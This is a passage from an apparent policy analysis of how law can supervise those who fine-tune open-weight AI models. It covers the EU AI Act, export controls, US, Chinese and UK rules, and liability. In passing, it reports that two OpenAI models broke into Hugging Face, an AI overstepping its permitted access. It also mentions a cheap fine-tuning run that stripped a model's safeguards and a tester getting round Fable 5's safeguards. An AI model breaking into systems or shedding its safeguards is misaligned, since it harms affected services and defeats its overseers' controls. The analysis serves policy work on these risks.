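Audit rights seem more realistic in contracts with companies that sell access to models. Moonshot's rule for Kimi K3 already leads many of these companies to negotiate with it. The technology blog Interconnected calls the rule's $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter when the weights came out.

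Moonshot could use these agreements to require identity checks on fine-tuning customers, tests of their derivatives and inspections by an outside body. Unlike an anonymous downloader, a large host has signed a contract, is easy to find and probably wants access to Moonshot's next model. It would therefore have a commercial reason to comply even if copyright in the weights gave Moonshot no protection.

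The licence terms published so far serve purposes other than safety. Databricks, a cloud data company, forbids its customers to use Moonshot's Kimi models or their output to build competing AI systems. This term protects Moonshot from rivals, but a customer could obey it and still make a very dangerous derivative.

European law may discourage developers from putting stricter conditions on fine-tuning in their licences. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests that developers could restrict the kinds of fine-tuning a licensee may do and make the licensee cover any resulting fines. But it warns that an open model with such terms could lose its exemptions under the EU's AI Act, which depend on people being free to use, modify and distribute the model. A developer that tries to supervise modifiers this way might therefore take on more legal duties itself.

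## Legal duties on whoever modifies a model

A statute can bind people who modify a model even if they never agreed to it, whereas a licence binds only those who accept it, and the developer can waive it. A statute can also give a public authority the right to inspect modifiers' work. Several governments now have such powers over AI developers. But most of their safety laws apply only above a threshold of computing power, and an ordinary fine-tuning run falls far below it. The laws that do cover small runs apply based on what the modified model does or what someone uses it for.

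### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the person or company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). As a rule of thumb, a change is significant enough if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

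The 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the line is at

6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To reach that threshold, a modifier would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many as in the fine-tuning run on 100 million tokens. This would take about 1.5 million H100-hours and cost nearly $6 million at $4 an hour, compared with about $120 for the fine-tuning run.

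If a modifier doesn't know how much computation training the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk (the level above which the Act presumes such risk) and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A modifier of the 70-billion-parameter model who couldn't estimate its training computation would therefore face a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. This is 63 times lower than the normal threshold, but still about 800 times the computation used in the fine-tuning run.

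The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a provider, read with one of its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles), supports the view that anyone who markets a modified model may be a provider. But the Act counts a model as marketed only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A hobbyist who uploads a modified model might therefore fall outside these rules, however much computation they used to modify it.

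### What a modifier above the line has to do

A modifier who becomes a provider must document the changes and the new training data, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data. These duties cover only the modification. If the modifier releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence, only the copyright policy and the data summary are required. None of these duties sets a safety standard for the modified model.

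The duties are stricter if the original model has systemic risk. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. An open-source licence does not exempt the modifier from these duties.

If a modification falls below the threshold, the original developer is the only provider. The Commission argues that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification would change a model's systemic risk. By implication, developers should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, presumably including the removal of safeguards. Treating the original developer as the only provider gives the authorities an identifiable company to question, but no information about who is making derivatives. With a fine-tuning service, it may even be unclear whether the customer or the host is the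 modifier. The guidelines suggest that this can depend on who controls the weights, which is usually the host.

Few modifiers seem to consider the Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4 million descriptive pages, a million discussions and 73 million change records on Hugging Face, and found just over 1,500 that mentioned the Act. Some of the pages included claims that the Act didn't apply because the model was not general-purpose. Statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible, often the next user, rather than how anyone complied. Most modifiers have no duties under these rules, so these findings aren't evidence of widespread lawbreaking.

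### What the AI Office can inspect

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, is independent of both developers and modifiers. It has had strong powers over providers since 2 August 2026. *Article 92* (European Commission) allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the provider's information is not enough, and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 93* (European Commission) allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

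*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights and to the machines that host it, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't watch what the examiners do. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

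A supervisor of fine-tuning would want most of these powers. But the Office can use them only against providers, so it couldn't demand the modified model from a hospital that had spent $120 on fine-tuning. It could still examine the original model and fine-tune it to see what modifiers could do with it. The findings might justify measures against the developer, though a recall wouldn't affect existing copies.

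The Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an approach that relies mainly on talks with companies and keeps the formal powers in reserve.

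The Office depends heavily on outside reports. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on a model, and tips from whistleblowers. It also quotes criticism from Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. If the authorities can miss an incident at one of the best-known AI companies, they are unlikely to notice an unannounced fine-tuning run.

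### Derivatives in high-risk systems

The AI Act also regulates AI systems, the products that people build around models. It treats some uses as high-risk, including choosing job applicants and certain medical uses, regardless of the size of any training run. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot service to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose, even though it hasn't changed any weights.

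A modifier can also become the provider by substantially changing a system that is already high-risk. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining counts as substantial only if the original provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment. Providers therefore have some control over how much fine-tuning can later be done without a new assessment. For example, a maker of recruitment software could describe yearly retraining on new applications in its first assessment. A customer who then retrained the software on staff attendance records to choose whom to promote would probably be making a substantial change.

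For some high-risk products, the law already requires the kind of outside check that third-party supervision needs. Many medical devices must pass an examination by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a government. A company that fine-tuned a model for such a device would have to show the notified body that it met the AI requirements too. For most other high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the postponed start dates for the AI requirements as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products.

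These checks test whether a system is fit for its declared purpose. They could catch a hospital tool that fine-tuning had made less accurate, but not a derivative made for cyberattacks, because nobody would submit it.

### State and federal law in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any the developer uses for fine-tuning or other material changes to an earlier model. But a person becomes a "frontier developer" only by using that much computing power themselves, so someone who modifies another developer's model can't count the original training toward the threshold. They would need about 2.4 million of the 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning runs to reach it.

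Frontier developers must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For smaller changes, the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm. Independent auditors would have checked developers' compliance every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Critics had argued, among other things, that it would discourage developers from releasing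 open models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it applies mainly to companies that train frontier models, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. By including them, the legislature at least recognised that a dangerous model can come from a much smaller training run than the original's.

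Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 under which the Department of Energy would test advanced models before release. The bill used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models. If so, no federal reviewer examines the original open-weight models or their derivatives under this programme.

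MacCarthy argues that the government should review open models too and ban those that fail. Critics reply that this is pointless because people can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can do the same to closed models through fine-tuning, and that a ban could apply to model hubs and cloud companies even if some copies remained available. A review would be more useful if the reviewers fine-tuned the model before testing it, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

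### China's rules for public services

China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials can inspect a service and require its provider to explain the source, scale and types of its training data. A company that fine-tunes an open model and offers it as a public chatbot can therefore come under supervision however little computing power it used. A company that uses its fine-tuned model only internally is not covered.

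This gives officials much more access to small modifiers than European or American law does. But political control is a large part of the purpose, so officials look for different things than a safety supervisor would. A modifier who publishes only the weights, without running a service, is also harder to reach this way.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which began as guidance and reached version 3.0 in September 2026, also addresses open-source communities. The 2025 version warned that defects in an open model can spread to models built on it, and that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Officials could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests might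 persuade them to.

### Offences based on what a model does

The UK's Crime and Policing legislation, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes information in electronic form, so it can cover an AI model's weights or an adapter file, regardless of how long the training took.

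In the UK, making a child sexual abuse image is a crime even for someone who only wants to check a model's safeguards, so developers and charities risked prosecution if they tested whether a model would produce one. In November 2025 the government added a power for ministers to authorise testers, such as AI companies and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes these images online. Authorised testers can examine a model without that risk, but they have no automatic right to enter anyone's premises or demand a privately held modified model.

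Prosecutors have to show that somebody made or adapted the model to produce illegal images. This might be easy with a specialised adapter, particularly if its maker advertised it or kept the training images. It is harder with a general model without safeguards, which may produce illegal images even if nobody adapted it to do so.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited supplying AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits supplying a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make such material if the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban applies to open-source systems too.

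According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the legislature's reasoning for the ban, providers should expect users to get around safeguards "without significant technical modification". This seems to spare a developer whose model becomes dangerous only after heavy retraining. But nobody has settled whether a LoRA run counts as significant, since it is a small technical change that can have a large effect. If it doesn't count, developers of open image models may have to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

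The ban covers only AI systems, so a file of weights may not qualify until somebody adds the software needed to use it. The ban on use also doesn't apply to purely personal activity, which leaves private users to national criminal law.

### Liability for harm

Liability law takes effect after an injury. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. A company that fine-tuned an open model into a health adviser could therefore have to compensate a patient injured by the adviser's bad advice, even if the original model was sound.

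The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. This is difficult with a fine-tuned model because the evidence is on the company's servers. The directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A claimant can obtain training records that no regulator has seen, but only after someone has been hurt.

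This gives a commercial modifier a good reason to test its derivative and keep records, but it does much less about deliberate misuse. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an anonymous modifier is hard to sue, and no modifier could pay for the damage from a successful biological attack. Gomes also notes that liability does not address non-commercial misuse.

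| Rule | When it reaches a modifier | Main duty | Who can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model rules | Modification uses over a third of the original training computation (indicative) | Document changes; copyright policy; data summary; more if systemic risk | AI Office and its appointed experts |
| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Substantial change to a high-risk system, or a new high-risk purpose | Assess the system and meet safety requirements | Public authorities; notified bodies for some products |
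| California's frontier law | Modifier personally uses over 10²⁶ operations | Publish reports; report incidents | No routine outside inspection |
| China's generative AI regulation | Derivative serves the public in China | Assess and register services that could influence opinion | Government inspectors |
| UK image-generator offence | Model made or adapted to create child abuse images | Don't make, possess or supply it | Police; authorised testers |
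| EU ban on abusive image systems | System intended for such images, or lacking reasonable safeguards | Don't supply it | Public authorities |
| EU product liability | Substantially modified product causes injury or damage | Pay compensation | Courts, through disclosure orders |

### Compute triggers against outcome triggers

Gomes calls the small amount of compute needed for the most dangerous changes a "regulatory blind spot". The ten-example fine-tuning run that undid many of Llama 2's safeguards takes roughly 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about a second on an H100. Meta trained the original model on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The threshold of one-third of that compute would be some 67 million times higher than the ten-example run. The original model also falls just short of 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's rough indicator of a general-purpose model, so these rules might not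 apply to it at all.

Larger projects can also stay below a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute on each answer instead of on training. Regulators would also struggle to catch a modifier who lied about how much compute it used. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no current regime has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

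Lowering the compute trigger would bring more people who modify models under these duties, but most of them would be harmless. People have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models alone. If a lower trigger required reports on 100,000 derivatives, the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit would need about 20 months of full-time work to spend one hour on each report, without testing any models. A hospital or a student would have to do the paperwork, while somebody making a dangerous derivative could choose not to file. This is a strong argument against a low trigger, though it doesn't show that the present one is in the right place.

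*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by kind instead. It would treat minor fine-tuning and changes to a model's standing instructions as insubstantial, and major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback, and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) as substantial. This would cover the deliberate removal of safeguards at any scale. But training that looks minor can also weaken safeguards by accident, so somebody would have to test the modified model to classify it correctly.

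Rules based on what a derivative does suit fine-tuning better, because they apply even to a one-second run and leave most modifiers unaffected. But they need better evidence. An authority has to find the derivative, show what it can do, and connect it to whoever made or supplied it. If the offence depends on purpose, the authority also needs evidence of that person's intent. Testing the derivative may take little computing. In the fairly small training set-ups that *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* examined, a full audit of a fine-tuned model took minutes to hours, so access mattered more than computing time.

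Lawmakers can also define the forbidden outcome more easily for some harms than for others. Almost nobody has a legitimate need for a model that makes child abuse images, so a ban on such models harms few honest users. But computer security teams need models that can find security flaws, and biologists need models that can help them study viruses. For these models, lawmakers would have to decide how much ability to allow and which users to exempt, and a regulator would need tests reliable enough to withstand a challenge in court.

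## Export controls as a precedent, and the limits of jurisdiction

Governments already supervise some products after sale. A company that buys advanced chips under an export licence accepts conditions on their use and transfer, and officials from the exporting country may visit to check compliance. Export licensing is probably the closest existing model for supervising the use of released weights. It works moderately well for goods that an inspector can count but badly for files.

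### Following a product after sale

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of products with both civilian and military uses. The exporter names the buyer and the intended use, often with a signed statement from the buyer, and the licence covers only that buyer and that use. If the buyer later sends the product to another country, this counts as a re-export and may need its own licence, even when nobody involved is American.

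Trusted buyers can become "validated end users", who agree to security conditions and inspections and then receive goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended this system for data centres. It also let buyers in 18 allied countries and territories receive advanced chips without a licence if they signed a certificate. The certificate included a promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold. A supervisor of fine-tuning would want a similar promise, but for much smaller training runs.

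Officials check some of these promises in person. In recent years, BIS has completed more than 1,000 end-use checks a year, compared with roughly 40,000 licence applications. The State Department's similar programme for weapons, Blue Lantern, has typically reported problems in around a fifth of its checks. Officials choose suspicious cases to check, so problems are presumably less common among exports overall. Inspectors also need the host country's consent. Since 2022, BIS's policy has been to restrict trade with a company if its government blocks a check for 60 days, and to tighten the restrictions after another 60.

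A deliberate violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei without permission.

Smugglers still get AI chips past export controls. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a company in Texas, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to the Justice Department, he and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. In a related case, prosecutors said that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China the year before. At that time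 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

The export control regime has a budget of roughly $200 million a year, criminal penalties and inspectors abroad, yet it misses a lot of hardware. It does raise the cost of getting chips, and it gives investigators shipping records, payments and serial numbers to follow.

Weights are much harder to track than servers. An inspector learns something useful by finding all 64 servers where they should be, but very little by finding a file of weights in its expected place, because the owner may already have copied it. Copying GLM-5.3's 1.5 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three hours and twenty minutes.

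### The exclusion for published technology

Published weights mostly escape export control for a legal reason as well. US export rules don't cover published technology or software, which broadly means anything made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. Posting a file on a website for anyone to download normally qualifies. Once a model's weights are public, an American can therefore send them to a colleague in China without a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

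The exclusion already has an exception. Since 2020 the same regulations have covered certain files for making the main part of a gun on a 3D printer, even when somebody has posted them online. The government could write a similar exception for some model weights, if the courts allowed it. A gated download whose terms forbid passing the file on might also fall outside the exclusion, because it restricts distribution. A developer using gated access could then be subject to export rules that a less cautious developer avoids by publishing its weights openly.

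### How the AI Diffusion Rule treated derivatives

The AI Diffusion Rule was the first US rule to put model weights on the export control list. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and BIS would refuse one by default for most countries. Users abroad could still send requests to such a model, because the rule put no new restrictions on access through a service.

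The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. The Bureau of Industry and Security did this mainly because it knew of no open model trained with that much computing power, and because it judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". For example, small companies and safety researchers could use the models, and governments could study their dangers. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal a weaker model than the one they could download.

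It dealt with fine-tuning explicitly. A model derived from published weights stayed exempt unless the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or more than 25% of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher. The benchmark appears to be the computation needed to match the best published model. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the binding text has 2.5.) A modifier could have done the 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning run about 600,000 times, at a cost of some $70 million, before reaching the lower limit:

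2.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 595,000.

Even that would not have made the derivative subject to control. The original training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the total would have been about 3.1 × 10²⁵, less than a third of the 10²⁶ threshold. A modifier who published the result would have been exempt anyway.

BIS was much stricter about derivatives of closed models. The rule extended US jurisdiction to some weights produced abroad with American technology, and a note specified that these included models someone had further trained, fine-tuned or compressed. The rule also tried to address distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the computation used to generate the data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the computation used to train it. A small model trained on the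 answers of a very large closed one could therefore cross the threshold.

This provision is well drafted, and a future law on fine-tuning could borrow it. But the outcome depended heavily on whether the original model was open. A controlled closed model stayed under control after a light modification, while the same modification of an equally capable open model needed no permission.

The rule was never really tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding it, two days before most companies had to comply. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* reports that BIS is not currently enforcing the control on model weights.

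### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A year later the same administration used export controls against two closed models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

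The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow way round the safeguards, which revealed a few minor software flaws. It said that the government already knew of these flaws and that other public models could find them too.

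The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, and that access began to return on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

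A government could thus stop a hosted model worldwide in one evening by sending a letter to one company, which it could not have done if the weights had been published. But the order was aimed at foreigners and cut off Americans too, which shows that such a power is hard to target when the company doesn't know who its customers are.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order may also have exceeded the government's powers. Handing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review argues that answering a user's request releases neither, because the user sees only the reply, not the weights. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has long treated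 cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible. The Harvard Law Review argues in response that a skilled person can also laboriously work out much of an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports. It would be odd to treat the mere possibility of distillation more strictly.

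Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. That definition might cover a model's answer if it helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would need proof that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act because export controls haven't traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online.

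The Harvard Law Review points to another weakness in the letter, which cited a regulation about military intelligence in a limited set of countries but restricted people from every country. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

Whether access counts as an export matters for fine-tuning services, because their customers often get access to the derivative model but not its weights. If access is an export, the government could require a licence before any foreigner fine-tunes a listed model, even though the weights never move. If it isn't, export law barely covers such services unless they hand over the weights. Congress could settle this, and Rozenshtein argues that it should set up a framework with standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch models on and off. The June letter included no standards or defined process,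 and it came from officials whose department was involved in a wider dispute between the administration and the company.

### Khawam's chokepoints

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are steps that people can't easily avoid and that only a few companies control. For an open-weight model, the candidates are the moment before publication, the chips, and the companies that host models or rent out computing power. These differ a lot in how much they would help with supervising fine-tuning.

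Before a model's weights are published, a government can deal with one developer and one set of weights. If it required a licence to release the most dangerous models, it could demand that testers fine-tune each model before evaluating it, and it could refuse the licence. Refusal would stop all later modifiers at once, because they can't fine-tune weights they can't get. But licensing only works for developers within the government's jurisdiction and models they haven't yet released.

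Export controls on AI have traditionally targeted chips. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that well-designed controls on chips, memory, networking and technical know-how delay China's progress in AI and give the United States time to strengthen its own position. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the policy has backfired. They say China's distance from the frontier shrank during three years of tightening restrictions, which pushed its companies to build cheaper models and give them away. The smaller gap doesn't show who is right, because nobody knows how small it would have been without the controls. This dispute matters less for fine-tuning. Controls that keep 100,000 chips out of a country may hold back its largest training runs, but someone modifying a model needs only eight, and one smuggler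 moved enough chips for hundreds of eight-chip servers.

Hosts and cloud companies are more useful, because the largest models are hard to modify without them. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses this chokepoint, but its threshold is about 760 H100s. A government could set a lower threshold for a short list of dangerous models.

Just Security objects to any export controls on open models. It argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads the weights, which would destroy open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. The second objection is particularly serious for supervision because export law applies only when a product crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. It would not cover an American who makes a dangerous derivative in Ohio for use in Ohio.

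### The encryption cases

The US government has tried to control published files before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP, spread around the world over the internet after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. By then people in many countries were using PGP, and the investigation had done nothing to recall it.

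The rules also led to odd results. In 1994 the State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing the source code of several encryption programs, but not a floppy disk with the same code. Zimmermann's supporters took advantage of this by printing PGP's source code as a book, which people abroad could scan.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 in his favour. It treated source code as speech and found that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained speech before publication, because officials had wide discretion and no firm deadline. But the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley*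 that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

The encryption cases are weaker precedents than people sometimes suggest. No appeals court decision striking down the controls still stands, and the government changed course partly because online commerce needed strong encryption and foreign companies were already selling it. BIS still controls some encryption software, and says in its regulations that it does this because of how the software functions and "not because of any informational value". The government would presumably make the same argument about model weights.

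### Are weights speech?

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech. Source code can express ideas as well as run a machine, because programmers write and read it. But nobody writes weights by hand, and nobody can read 70 billion of them. Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright start from a similar observation, although the legal tests for copyright and speech differ.

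On the other side, weights might count as speech because researchers publish them so that others can study how models work, much as they publish data. A court might also protect the developer's choices about how a model should answer. Even if weights count as speech, a court could uphold a restriction aimed at what the weights do. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for copying DVDs was speech, but still allowed an order against posting it online because the order targeted the program's function.

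Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime without waiting for the courts to decide. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, courts to review those decisions promptly, and the government to justify any refusal. A regulator could probably meet these requirements for a few dozen powerful new models a year, but it would be very hard to meet them for derivatives, given how many files users upload to Hugging Face every day.

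Some forms of supervision avoid most of this problem. Checking the identity of someone who rents chips doesn't restrict what they publish, and neither does requiring a hospital's supplier to pass a test before selling a diagnostic tool. The constitutional risk is greatest where the supervisor can forbid publication, which is also where supervision would do the most good.

### A supervisor's reach ends at the border

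Suppose a company in Beijing publishes a model. Somebody in Brazil fine-tunes it on a rented server in Malaysia, then uploads the modified model to an American hosting site, and people in 50 countries download it. China can question the developer, Malaysia can ask the server's owner for records, and the United States can order the hosting site to remove the file. Only Brazil can easily arrest the person who fine-tuned the model, and that person may not have broken any Brazilian law.

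This is the usual case, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on the marketplace OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all users, and the figures leave out models that companies run themselves, but the change is very large.

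US law can apply abroad. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, the United States claimed jurisdiction over closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. Such claims work when the foreign company needs American chips, banks or customers. A large Chinese developer may need some of these, but an anonymous person modifying a downloaded model on an old server needs none of them.

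Countries can also act together. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on trade with the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Even this fairly close group failed to prevent serious violations. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machinery and control equipment that it could use to make quieter submarine propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses CoCom's history to examine whether export controls on China will be as effective as their advocates claim.

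CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, not including China. In 2013 its members agreed to control "intrusion software", which is used to break into computers. Security researchers protested that the wording would stop them from sharing newly found flaws with colleagues abroad, and the members added exemptions in 2017. A list of dangerous derivatives would probably face the same difficulty with hacking models. It would also need China's agreement to have much effect, whereas CoCom only had to keep technology away from its members' rivals.

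### The American debate on Chinese open models

In 2026 American officials began to consider restricting Chinese open models directly. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration would almost certainly put several Chinese tech firms on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, in order to shield the money invested in America's leading models. By September, according to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table", and the debate had extended to making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

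Supporters of restrictions argue that a capable open model may help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that nobody can withdraw it after release. They add that Chinese models may reflect state censorship, and that using a Chinese company's own service may send sensitive data to China. American developers also complain that Chinese companies have distilled their models, which would let a rival give away abilities that cost a great deal to develop. Lawfare accepts that the risks of misuse, censorship and data loss are real, but argues that the public debate has been too absolute.

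Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter warning the government against broad restrictions on open models. They have commercial interests at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft earns money from hosting open models. But many smaller businesses also depend on models they can adapt and run themselves.

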